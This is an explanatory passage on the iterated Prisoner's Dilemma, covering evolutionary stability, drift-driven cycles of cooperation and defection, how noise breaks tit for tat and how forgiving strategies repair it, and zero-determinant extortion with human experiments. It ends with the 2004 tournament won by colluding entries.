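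Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without random moves can hold out against every mixture of rare newcomers. Brembs (1996), in the review *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, applies this argument to tit for tat, using two newcomers. Tit for two tats always cooperates with tit for tat and scores the same. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner.

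With w at 0.9, tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat take turns exploiting each other, and tit for tat earns 23.7 points. Tit for two tats ignores suspicious tit for tat's opening defection and earns 27, because both players cooperate from the second round on. As long as mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, tit for two tats outscores tit for tat and can replace it.

Cooperation survives this invasion. Suspicious players earn 32 points from tit for two tats, slightly more than the 30 that tit for two tats players earn from each other, so they spread. But two suspicious players defect against each other forever, which stops their growth at about a tenth of the population. The danger is a later invader that defects in every second round, as Tester did against forgiving partners, because it would earn 40.5 points from tit for two tats.

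The weakness is general. Every strategy has rules for situations that never come up when it plays its own kind. A newcomer can have different rules for those situations and still score the same, so selection can't remove it. If a third strategy then creates one of those situations, the difference begins to affect scores. With Axelrod's payoffs, Boyd and Lorberbaum's result holds for any w above 1/3, and Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended it in 1994 to strategies that use chance.

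Boyd later showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a strategy can be stable, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Mistakes make every situation come up sooner or later, so any difference between two strategies eventually shows in how they play. Always defect meets Boyd's condition. Tit for tat fails it because, after its partner defects by accident, it would earn more by cooperating (30 points when w is 0.9) than by retaliating (26.3).

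### How always cooperate lets always defect in

The damage a few defectors do to a population of tit-for-tat players depends on how far always cooperate has spread through it by drift. The table shows three populations with w = 0.9, each starting with 5 percent defectors. Strategies multiply in proportion to their scores.

| Always cooperate at the start | Tit for tat at the start | What happens to the defectors |
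|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | They decline from the first generation |
| 60% | 35% | They reach 37% by generation 15, then die out |
| 90% | 5% | They reach 97% by generation 10 |

In the middle case, the defectors run out of players to exploit. The average score falls from 29 to about 21 before the tit-for-tat players, who now do better than anyone else, bring it back up. Unconditional cooperators end up at about 16 percent of the population, so it is better protected against defectors than before, until drift makes unconditional cooperators more common again.

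In the last case, a population collapse, tit for tat makes up only about 2 percent of players by generation 10. It needs 1/17, or about 6 percent, to spread among defectors when players meet at random.

Drift can also restore cooperation after a collapse. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a route that starts with suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among defectors it always defects, so it scores the same as they do and can spread by chance. The next strategy to arrive cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. It earns 27 points from a suspicious player, who copies its opening cooperation, and 8.1 from a defector. Defectors earn 10 from each other. Once suspicious players make up slightly more than a tenth of the population, the new strategy outscores the other two.

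García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, had already proved that, in long enough games, every equilibrium has a route like this out of it. In their simulations, strategies could grow to any length and mutate into any other strategy. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. In populations of more than 500 players, over 80 percent of moves out of an equilibrium happened through neutral newcomers.

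They conclude that smarter strategies won't end the cycles and that researchers should pay more attention to how new strategies arise. The theorem doesn't determine how often cooperation breaks down or how long it lasts, so it can hold both for a population that cooperates most of the time and for one that rarely does. The proof also depends on different strategies doing equally well, so that selection favors none of them, and Boyd showed that regular mistakes can remove that condition.

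### What survives of Axelrod's advice

Glynatsi and colleagues replaced Axelrod's list with five recommendations:

- Be nice when games are long or free of noise.
- Be quick to retaliate in short games and generous in noisy ones.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the field.

Of the traits Axelrod recommended, niceness has held up best. In 1980 an entrant might have submitted a nice program simply because Axelrod's report advised it. Harper and colleagues rewarded their trained strategies only for points, and the best of them still never defected first. They think harsh retaliators in the training field may have steered the strategies away from exploitation, so a gentler field might have produced more exploitative ones.

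Retaliation is still necessary, partly because, as the drift example shows, retaliators keep defectors from spreading and so protect the unconditional cooperators around them. A single tournament can't show this effect. But tit for tat seems to retaliate too strictly. Winners in the random fields cooperated about half the time after a partner had exploited them, though many winners of short games never did.

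The advice to be a little envious is mostly consistent with Axelrod's advice. He warned against trying to beat each partner, and the results for always defect support him, since it wins many matches but scores poorly. Glynatsi and colleagues found that winners are often somewhat exploitative, though less so than strategies designed to extort points from every partner. They did not record individual matches, but they suggest that winners may exploit weak partners while cooperating with strong ones, as Harper and colleagues' trained strategies did. However, the success of those trained strategies contradicts Axelrod's advice not to be too clever.

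The case for clarity is harder to settle with tournaments. A clear strategy benefits when its partner is trying to work out how it will respond, but most programs in the library follow fixed rules and don't try to predict their partner, so a 64-entry table loses little by being hard to read.

Adapting to the field is the least practical recommendation, because a player can't know in advance how often the other entries will cooperate. In most formats the winner cooperated about as often as the average entry, but this doesn't show that matching the average causes success, and all the measured features together explained only about 37 to 54 percent of the variation in rank. Tit for tat gets close to the average without any planning, because it ends up cooperating with each partner about as often as that partner cooperates with it. Glynatsi and colleagues think this may explain its early success.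 In 1980, when the field cooperated on three moves out of four, copying the partner was hard to improve on, but in a field with many exploitable programs, it misses points that the trained strategies collect.

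## Mistakes and forgiveness

In Axelrod's tournaments, every move was carried out as chosen and reported correctly to the other player. In other settings, people press the wrong key, orders get lost, and one side mistakes a friendly act for a hostile one. One such error can disrupt a game between two tit-for-tat players who would otherwise have cooperated to the end.

### How one slip becomes a feud

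Suppose that A and B both play tit for tat and A defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C | D | D (slip) | D | D |
| B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D |

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in round 3. B retaliates in round 4, while A copies B's cooperation from round 3 and scores nothing. They swap roles every round after that, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. In round 8 it is A's turn to cooperate, but A defects by mistake again. Both have now defected in the same round, so they keep defecting, for 1 point each a round, until one of them makes a third mistake. If B had made the mistake in round 8 instead, by cooperating, both would have gone back to cooperating.

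A pair of tit-for-tat players is therefore always in one of three conditions: peace, feud or mutual defection. A mistake during peace starts a feud, and so does a mistake during mutual defection. A mistake during a feud leads to peace or to mutual defection with equal probability, depending on who makes it. Every second mistake thus puts the pair into a feud, and the other mistakes divide evenly between the other two conditions. Mistakes are equally likely in all three, so in the long run the pair spends half its time feuding, a quarter at peace and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player's average is

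(3 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

(Sometimes both players slip in the same round. Counting those cases gives the same answer.)

The long-run average does not depend on the error rate. It is the same for one mistake in a thousand moves as for one in ten, and rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds, and the players average 2.46 points a round in a 200-round game. In games that last ten rounds on average, they still get 2.90. Noise mostly harms long relationships, where reciprocity otherwise works best.

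When moves are subject to noise, two tit for tat players average 2.25 points per move in the long run, the same as two players who toss a coin before every move. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat's performance falls drastically even at arbitrarily low noise. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, ran 500-round matches in Axelrod-Python at many noise levels and found that the comparison with a random player held. At very low noise, even 500 rounds is too short for the average to settle. With 1 percent noise, the average over 500 rounds should still be about 2.34.

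### Five repairs

Tit for tat responds to an accidental defection exactly as it responds to a deliberate one. A fix has to end the resulting retaliation quickly without rewarding partners who defect on purpose. The table compares how tit for tat and five possible fixes handle the same accident when both players use the same strategy. The last two columns come from a separate 200-round game without noise against always defect, in which two players who always defect would get 200 points each.

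| Strategy | Player who slips | Partner | Points the pair loses | Score against always defect | Always defect's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D C D C D C | C D C D C D | 1 a round, until the next mistake | 199 | 204 |
| Tit for two tats | D C C C C C | C C C C C C | 1 | 198 | 208 |
| Generous tit for tat | D C D C, until someone forgives | C D C D, until someone forgives | 3 on average | 133 | 469 |
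| Contrite tit for tat | D C C C C C | C D C C C C | 2 | 199 | 204 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D D C C C C | C D C C C C | 5 | 100 | 600 |
| Gradual | D C D C C C | C D C C C C | 3 | 165 | 340 |

Tit for two tats ignores a single accidental defection, and always defect can exploit it for only one more round than it can exploit tit for tat. But a partner that defects every second round, as Tester did in 1980, averages 4 points a round against it, while tit for two tats averages 1.5.

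Generous tit for tat deals with that partner by forgiving at random. In the table it forgives one defection in three, so a feud lasts for two retaliations on average. A player should not let the other side know when the next kindness is due, according to *Forgiveness Math*, a Discover magazine article about the mathematician Karl Sigmund. But generous tit for tat also keeps forgiving a steady defector, who collects 5 points in about a third of the rounds.

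Contrite tit for tat makes the player who made a mistake responsible for restoring cooperation. It tracks each player's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against someone in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when its own standing is good and its partner's is not. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates once while A, now in bad standing, cooperates. Both then return to cooperation. A player who defected on purpose would get 5 points and then 0, one point less than from two rounds of mutual cooperation.

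Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found contrite tit for tat as good as tit for tat at invading a population of defectors and much better at overcoming mistaken moves when its partner also uses it. But it is vulnerable to mistakes of perception. If A cooperates and B thinks A defected, B retaliates. As far as A knows, it has done nothing wrong, so it sees B's move as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. Both believe they are in the right, and the retaliation continues. Contrition works only if the two players agree about who did what. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) similarly classes a player's standing as public information. It presents a rule that corrects mistaken moves without a record of standing, by combining tit for tat with its reverse, which cooperates only after the partner defects.

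Win-stay, lose-shift needs no record of standing either. A has just earned 5, so A defects again. B has just earned 0, so B switches to defection. Both then earn 1, and both switch to cooperation. This takes only two rounds, but it loses more points than the other quick repairs, and the whole loss falls on B, who gets 1 point over those rounds while A gets 6, as much as cooperation would have earned. Against always defect, win-stay, lose-shift does worse than any other strategy in the table because it switches back to cooperation after every round of mutual defection. The defector gets 600 points, the same as each player would earn if both always cooperated.

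Gradual, a strategy from the 1990s, answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two, the third with three, and so on. After each punishment it cooperates twice, whatever the partner does, to calm things down. Those two rounds end the feud in the table, because A's retaliation in the third round falls within them and B ignores it. Against always defect, Gradual cooperates less and less often as the game goes on, for a total of 35 times in 200 rounds. But it also counts accidental defections, so in a long noisy game a partner's tenth slip brings a ten-round punishment.

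### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit for tat forgives a defection with probability q, and a higher q makes feuds shorter. The pair loses an average of 1/q points for each mistake, which is 10 points if the players forgive one defection in ten and 3 if they forgive one in three. With 1 percent noise, forgiving one in ten raises each player's long-run average from tit for tat's 2.25 points per round to 2.91, and forgiving one in three raises it to 2.97.

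The upper limit comes from partners who defect deliberately. Write T for the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0), and assume a long game. A partner might defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gains T − R in the first round. In the next round generous tit for tat retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the partner then gets S instead of R. The defection doesn't pay if

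T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), which simplifies to q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Or the partner might defect in every round. It then gets T whenever generous tit for tat forgives and P whenever it doesn't, and this doesn't pay if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, which simplifies to q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

A safe q has to pass both tests, so the limit is the smaller of the two values:

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

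With the usual payoffs, the first value is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. If a player forgives 40 percent of defections, a steady defector averages only 2.6 points a round against it, less than the 3 for cooperating. But a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 points in one round and an average of 1.2 in the next, or 3.1 a round. Alternating beats cooperating when the player forgives more than 1/3 of defections, and steady defection also does when it forgives more than 1/2.

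Shorter games leave less room for forgiveness because they may end before a player can retaliate. If another round follows with probability w, the first test becomes q ≤ 1 − 2/(3w) with the usual payoffs. The limit on q is about 0.26 when w is 0.9 and zero when w is 2/3. When w is below 2/3, even strict tit for tat can't deter alternation.

Many later models use a simpler version of the dilemma, the donation game, in which a cooperator loses c points and the partner gains a larger number, b. In this game both tests give the same limit on forgiveness, 1 − c/b, so players can forgive more when c is small relative to b.

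### The right repair depends on the partner

Molander had concluded that some unconditional generosity could repair tit for tat without inviting exploitation. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) tested a range of strategies in a computer tournament with noise. The effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did, and tit for tat performed rather poorly. It also fell out of the top ten when Knight and colleagues reran the 1980 entries with noise.

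*Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* treats the problem more generally and finds a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit when players can't observe each other perfectly. It also finds that noise can help certain nice strategies, because a mistake can end a conflict as well as start one. Without noise, two players who open with a defection and then copy each other would score 1 point a round forever. With noise, their average gradually rises to 2.25, the same level that the average for two tit-for-tat players falls to.

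Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift, using tournaments, an ecological simulation and theoretical analysis. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat was better when they had. This is because generous tit for tat can end a feud whoever started it, while contrite tit for tat ends only the feuds it starts. If an ordinary tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, contrite tit for tat retaliates, the partner retaliates in turn, and neither makes amends. But if everyone is contrite, whoever defects by mistake makes amends at once, so nobody needs to offer forgiveness that a defector could exploit.

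### From defectors to cooperators and back

Nowak and Sigmund asked whether a population of strategies would evolve toward generosity. They started with 100 strategies that had randomly chosen degrees of forgiveness, let the successful ones multiply, and added a small chance of mistakes. Generous strategies won the first runs, but Nowak then discovered that the random number generator he had written produced some strategies, including tit for tat, too often. After he fixed it, strategies close to "always defect" took over every time.

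Discover reports that two weeks passed before the pair found that including tit for tat at the start, even at 1 percent of the population, reversed the result. Defectors still dominated for about 100 generations while they wiped out the unconditional cooperators. With nobody left to exploit, the defectors declined and tit-for-tat players spread. By about generation 300, generous tit for tat had replaced tit for tat. Sigmund compared tit for tat to a police force that is needed for cooperation to start but later dies out.

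Generous players can't establish cooperation among defectors by themselves. A player that forgives a third of defections averages 2/3 of a point a round against a defector, while the defector earns 2.33 from it and 1 from other defectors. If everyone meets at random, the generous players come out ahead only when they already make up more than a third of the population. Strict tit for tat scores only one point less per game against a defector than another defector would, so in long games a handful of players is enough to come out ahead. Once tit for tat has spread, generous players do better under noise. With 1 percent noise, tit-for-tat players average 2.25 with one another, and a generous newcomer among them averages about 2.92.

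The success of generous players can leave them vulnerable to defectors. When hardly any defectors remain, an unconditional cooperator among generous tit-for-tat players earns the same 2.97 points a round as they do at 1 percent noise, so drift can make such cooperators common. In long games, a lone defector outscores everyone once unconditional cooperators exceed a quarter of such a population. Among strict tit-for-tat players the threshold would be one half, because they stop cooperating with defectors after the first round. Generosity ends feuds within pairs, but it also makes the population easier to invade.

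Defectors then spread through the unconditional cooperators. This is the population collapse described in the first section, and after it the cycle starts again with a few strict reciprocators.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, measured how long a population spends in each part of the cycle. They simulated 100 players of the donation game who could use only always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat or its reverse, with 1 percent noise. New strategies appeared so rarely that all the players normally used the same one. The population played always defect 61.9 percent of the time. This stage lasts longest because it takes two tit-for-tat players to gain an advantage over defectors, while a single unconditional cooperator does better than tit-for-tat players and a single defector does better than unconditional cooperators.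 A lone tit-for-tat newcomer had a 1.3 percent chance of taking over a population of defectors, barely above the 1 percent expected by chance.

When strategies could forgive at random, populations kept cooperating for much longer, but only if the cost of cooperating was low relative to the benefit. Selection favored generous strategies when the cost was below about a quarter of the benefit, and always defect when it was above two-fifths.

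### Can win-stay, lose-shift stop the cycle?

Cooperation becomes vulnerable in the cycle as unconditional cooperators slowly spread. Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports simulations in which win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well because it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points, counts that as a win and keeps defecting until the next mistake. When mistakes are rare, it ends up defecting half the time, so the unconditional cooperator averages only 1.5 points a round. Win-stay, lose-shift players average about 2.95 with one another at 1 percent noise. Unconditional cooperators therefore can no longer spread by chance, and neither can the defectors who depend on them.

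This protection comes with a weakness against defectors. Always defect alternately earns 5 and 1 against win-stay, lose-shift, and its average of 3 equals the usual payoff for mutual cooperation. Any chance that the game will end gives the defector an advantage, because it gets the 5 first. A more cautious version returns to cooperation after mutual defection only nine times in ten, which holds a steady defector to an average of 2.89. But two cautious players take longer to resume cooperating after an accident. Baek and colleagues found that variants that return to cooperation more readily can therefore displace the cautious ones, and these more forgiving variants are easier for always defect to invade.

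In one study of the donation game, a population could choose among all 16 memory-one strategies that don't use chance. When the cost of cooperating was below half the benefit, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy, with a 26.0 percent share against 10.9 percent for always defect. With strong selection, its share could reach almost 100 percent. When the cost was above half the benefit, always defect led with 26.6 percent, and win-stay, lose-shift fell to 7.8 percent.

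They also found a strategy that cooperates only after its partner has exploited it, with cooperation probabilities (0, 1, 0, 0). It did well at intermediate costs, even though always defect can beat it. It behaves like always defect against almost every newcomer but occasionally cooperates with copies of itself, and the few strategies that could displace it almost never arise.

Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on both players moving at the same time. If they take turns, each responding to the latest move, a mistake starts an endless cycle of two defections and one cooperation. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports scores for an alternating game with mistakes. Two unconditional cooperators earn 190 each, two tit-for-tat players earn 104.5 and two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 106.5. When tit for tat meets win-stay, lose-shift, they correct each other's mistakes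 and earn 176.7 and 162.3. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that every stable cooperative memory-one strategy in the alternating game must involve chance, and that none is safe from all new strategies. In its simulations, however, cooperation falls by less than these findings would suggest.

### What large populations change

Most of these simulations used about 100 players and let new strategies appear only rarely. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, tried populations of up to 100,000. In each generation, a fixed share of the players switched to a randomly chosen strategy. Each of the others could copy a randomly chosen player, and was more likely to do so the better that player had done. The random strategies often had probabilities of cooperating near 0 or 1, because most of the strategies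 that matter do.

With 100 players and rare new strategies, memory-one players mostly failed to cooperate in the donation game, as earlier work would predict. With 1,000 players and 1 percent of them switching strategies at random each generation, memory-one players reached nearly the highest possible payoff in every version of the prisoner's dilemma that Nowak tried. Cooperation stayed high even when the cost was 99.7 percent of the benefit, far above the limits of one quarter and one half that Baek and colleagues had found.

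When new strategies appear often, they keep supplying the strict reciprocators who can break up a population of defectors, which shortens periods of defection. In large populations they also maintain a mixture of strategies, which slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation. In a population of 100, however, more new strategies make cooperative periods shorter. Too many reduce cooperation at any population size. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5 and 5 percent of players switched strategies at random each generation. Above that, random switching overwhelmed selection and the population hovered between cooperation and defection.

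This changes the estimate of how often cooperation collapses more than the explanation of why it does. Nowak's cooperative populations typically failed because reciprocators had drifted into being too lenient, the same weakness that ends the dominance of generous tit for tat. The result also depends on low noise. In most runs, a player had only about a one in 10,000 chance of doing the opposite of what its strategy prescribed, a hundredth of the rate that Baek and colleagues used, though Nowak reports that the outcome holds as long as noise isn't too high. It also requires a steady supply of players who try something new, at least a few of whom still punish defection when it is rare.

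## Exploiters: extortion and collusion

A reciprocator can calculate how much forgiveness is safe against a partner who defects every round or every second round. Some exploiters are cleverer, such as Tester and Tranquilizer, which probed for weak partners in Axelrod's second tournament. An extorter, which doesn't need weak partners, follows a fixed rule that ties the two players' scores together, so that its partner can gain one point only by giving the extorter several. A colluder relies on other programs, entered by the same people, that deliberately lose to it so that it comes first.

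### How an extorter ties two scores together

William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, came across extortion by accident. He had written a program to search for stable pairs of memory-one strategies, and it kept crashing at points that all lay on one plane. He recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, that the program wrongly assumed a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. He showed the puzzle to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who emailed him the general solution a day later.

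In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a memory-one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant because each one makes a certain matrix determinant equal zero.

One of their extorters cooperates with probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) after CC, CD, DC and DD. The table gives these probabilities in twenty-sixths, along with each player's surplus, which is its score in the last round minus the 1 point for mutual defection.

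| Last round (extorter's move first) | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Extorter's surplus | Partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| CD | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After CC, the extorter has just cooperated and cooperates again with probability 22/26, a drop of 4/26. After DC, it has just defected and cooperates with probability 7/26, a rise of 7/26. In every row, the change in twenty-sixths equals the extorter's surplus minus three times the partner's. This gives 2 − 6 = −4 for CC, −1 − 12 = −13 for CD and 4 + 3 = 7 for DC.

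Over a long game the changes average out to zero, because the extorter can't switch from cooperating to defecting more often than it switches back, give or take one. The extorter's surplus minus three times the partner's must therefore also average zero:

extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1).

The argument makes no assumption about how the partner plays. Press and Dyson call the 3 the extortion factor, χ. With Axelrod's payoffs, the general recipe is

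(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0),

where φ sets how sharply the extorter reacts and can be anything above 0 and up to 1/(4χ + 1). The example has χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the recipe gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit for tat. Tit for tat therefore belongs to the same family and forces the two scores to be equal, which is why it finished its games in 1980 level with its partners or a few points behind.

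Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's score at any value from 1 to 3. A player who uses (4/5, 2/5, 2/5, 1/5), for example, holds its partner to an average of exactly 2 points a round, however the partner plays. No player can fix its own score in this way. In the Edge discussion, Press suggested that two players who understood these strategies could make an enforceable treaty in which each set the other's score to 3. Neither could then gain by defecting, and if one broke the treaty, the other could lower the violator's score by the same amount for the same length of time.

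A longer memory doesn't help the victim either. Press and Dyson proved that against a player who remembers only the last round, any player with a longer memory gets the same result as some player who also remembers only the last round. The economist Drew Fudenberg pointed out to them that this isn't so surprising, since a player has a reason to take the past into account only if the other player does.

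### Why the victim does best by yielding

Suppose the partner cooperates in every round. Only CC and DC can then occur. The extorter leaves CC with probability 4/26 and returns to it from DC with probability 7/26, so in the long run 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. The partner averages

3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91,

and the extorter averages

(3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73.

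The partner can average at most 21/11 points per round against the extorter, and it reaches that only by never defecting. Three times the extorter's points in a round plus twice the partner's equals 15 whenever the partner cooperates, and 10 or 5 when it defects, so the long-run average of this sum can't exceed 15. The extorter's average score is always 3 times the partner's minus 2. Substituting this into the sum shows that 11 times the partner's average score is at most 21.

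| Partner | Partner's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Plays tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Against the extorter, tit for tat does as badly as always defect. If tit for tat and the extorter both open by cooperating, they first defect together after about ten rounds on average, and neither cooperates again. This pair collapse also lowers the extorter's score.

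Press and Dyson simulated a partner with no insight, which started from always defect and adjusted its strategy in small steps, keeping whatever raised its own score. With an extortion factor of 5, the partner ended up cooperating fully in every run they tried, scoring 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94, though they did not prove that this must happen. A higher factor gives the partner less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows without limit, the extorter's best score approaches 13/3 and the partner's falls toward 1, the score it could get by defecting.

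The advice to yield assumes that the extorter will never change its strategy. If the partner always defects instead of cooperating, it loses 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73. An extorter that notices this might settle for a smaller extortion factor. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter is paying attention and might change its strategy in response.

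When two extorters meet, each enforces a surplus three times the other's. Both conditions hold only if the surpluses are zero, so the players end in mutual defection. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised this problem in the Edge discussion. They objected to the word "evolutionary" in the paper's title because the paper's victim is a single player who adapts. In an evolving population, a successful strategy increasingly meets copies of itself.

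### Extorters in tournaments and populations

Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commentary on Press and Dyson's paper, ran a tournament modeled on Axelrod's that included an extorter with a factor of 2 and a generous zero-determinant strategy called ZDGTFT-2. The generous strategy scored high despite winning few matches, while the extorter won many but scored low. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) reports the same pattern among 204 strategies. Most match wins go to strategies that extort, often in games locked in mutual defection, and the highest scorers don't extort each other. Extorters did not top the largest of the 2025 reruns either. Almost all of its top fifteen were trained strategies, according to Knight's blog post *A new preprint* (2025).

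Extorters fare even worse in evolving populations. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. The exception is players who can recognize their own kind, since they can cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. But this advantage is likely to be short-lived, because other strategies evolve to counteract the recognition.

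Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, concluded that extortion can't be the outcome of evolution but can catalyze the emergence of cooperation. The worked example suggests how. In a population of extorters with a factor of 3, everyone averages 1 point a round, but a lone unconditional cooperator averages 1.91 and so spreads. Among players who always defect, it would get nothing. With only extorters and unconditional cooperators, the population settles at four extorters for every five cooperators, and everyone averages about 2.5.

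Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found a setting that favors extortion, the relation between a host species and the microbes living inside it. If two populations evolve at different speeds, the slower one can keep its strategy while the faster one adapts to it, much as a player adapts to an extorter whose strategy is fixed.

### The generous version

A generous zero-determinant strategy works from the top of the scale instead of the bottom. It ties together the two players' shortfalls from the 3 points for mutual cooperation, and takes the larger shortfall itself. With probabilities (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), for instance,

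3 − partner's score = 1/3 × (3 − own score).

If the partner defects now and then, both lose, but the generous player loses three times as much. The partner's best reply is again to cooperate in every round, and both then earn 3. Two generous players also earn 3 each, so the strategy's payoff doesn't fall as it spreads.

Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies of this kind resist replacement by any other strategy and can replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy. In some conditions they outperformed even win-stay, lose-shift. The exception makes sense because a player in a population of two needs only to outscore its partner to have the highest score.

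### People against extorters

In theory, a person facing an extorter should give in. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against one of four programs without knowing how long the game would last or whether the opponent was human. Two programs extorted, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous. A point on Axelrod's scale was worth 10 cents. Against a student who always cooperated, the stronger extorter would have earned about 37 cents a round, while a generous program could average at most 30.

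| Program | Program's average per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extorter | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extorter | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generous program | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generous program | 23.7 cents |

Both extorters earned more than the students they played, as their strategies mathematically guarantee, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extorters. The students cooperated in 68 percent of rounds with a generous program and in 34 percent with an extorter. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter never cooperated.

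A student who cut back cooperation with the strong extorter by 10 percent lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues thought it unlikely that students held back only because they hadn't had time to learn that full cooperation would earn them more. The generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the students said afterward that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

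A later experiment under different conditions got the opposite ranking. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played 500 rounds and knew that their opponent was a computer. Extorters averaged 2.94 points a round and generous programs 2.26. After enough practice, people cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous programs. This fits Press and Dyson's account fairly well, since there is little point in punishing a program that won't change its strategy, although the experiment changed the length of the game as well as what people knew. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that extorters hold out against a partner's punishment when they also earn a bonus for outcompeting that partner.

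### Partners and rivals

Game theorists now sort many of these strategies by what they guarantee against any opponent in a long game. A rival strategy never ends up with less than the other player. The extorters and always defect are rivals. A partner strategy cooperates with its own kind and never lets the other player average more than 3 points. The other player can average exactly 3 only if the partner does too. Generous zero-determinant strategies are partners, and so is generous tit for tat as long as it forgives no more than the safe limit.

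Tit for tat is both a partner and a rival when nobody makes mistakes, because it earns 3 points a round with a copy of itself and equalizes the scores. With noise, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25, so tit for tat is no longer a partner. Murase and Baek designed a strategy with a three-round memory that remains both even when players occasionally make mistakes, which they call "friendly rivalry". *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* extends the idea to larger groups.

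Neither guarantee covers a third player who changes the rankings. A tournament compares a player's total score with the totals of other players, including some it may never have harmed, so accomplices can improve one player's rank by raising its total and lowering everyone else's.

### The 2004 anniversary tournament

To mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organized new tournaments in 2004. They added a league with noise and, unlike Axelrod, invited researchers to enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton used this rule to take the first three places in the standard league. In the university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, Lewis (2004) credited a method that let programs recognize each other and collude.

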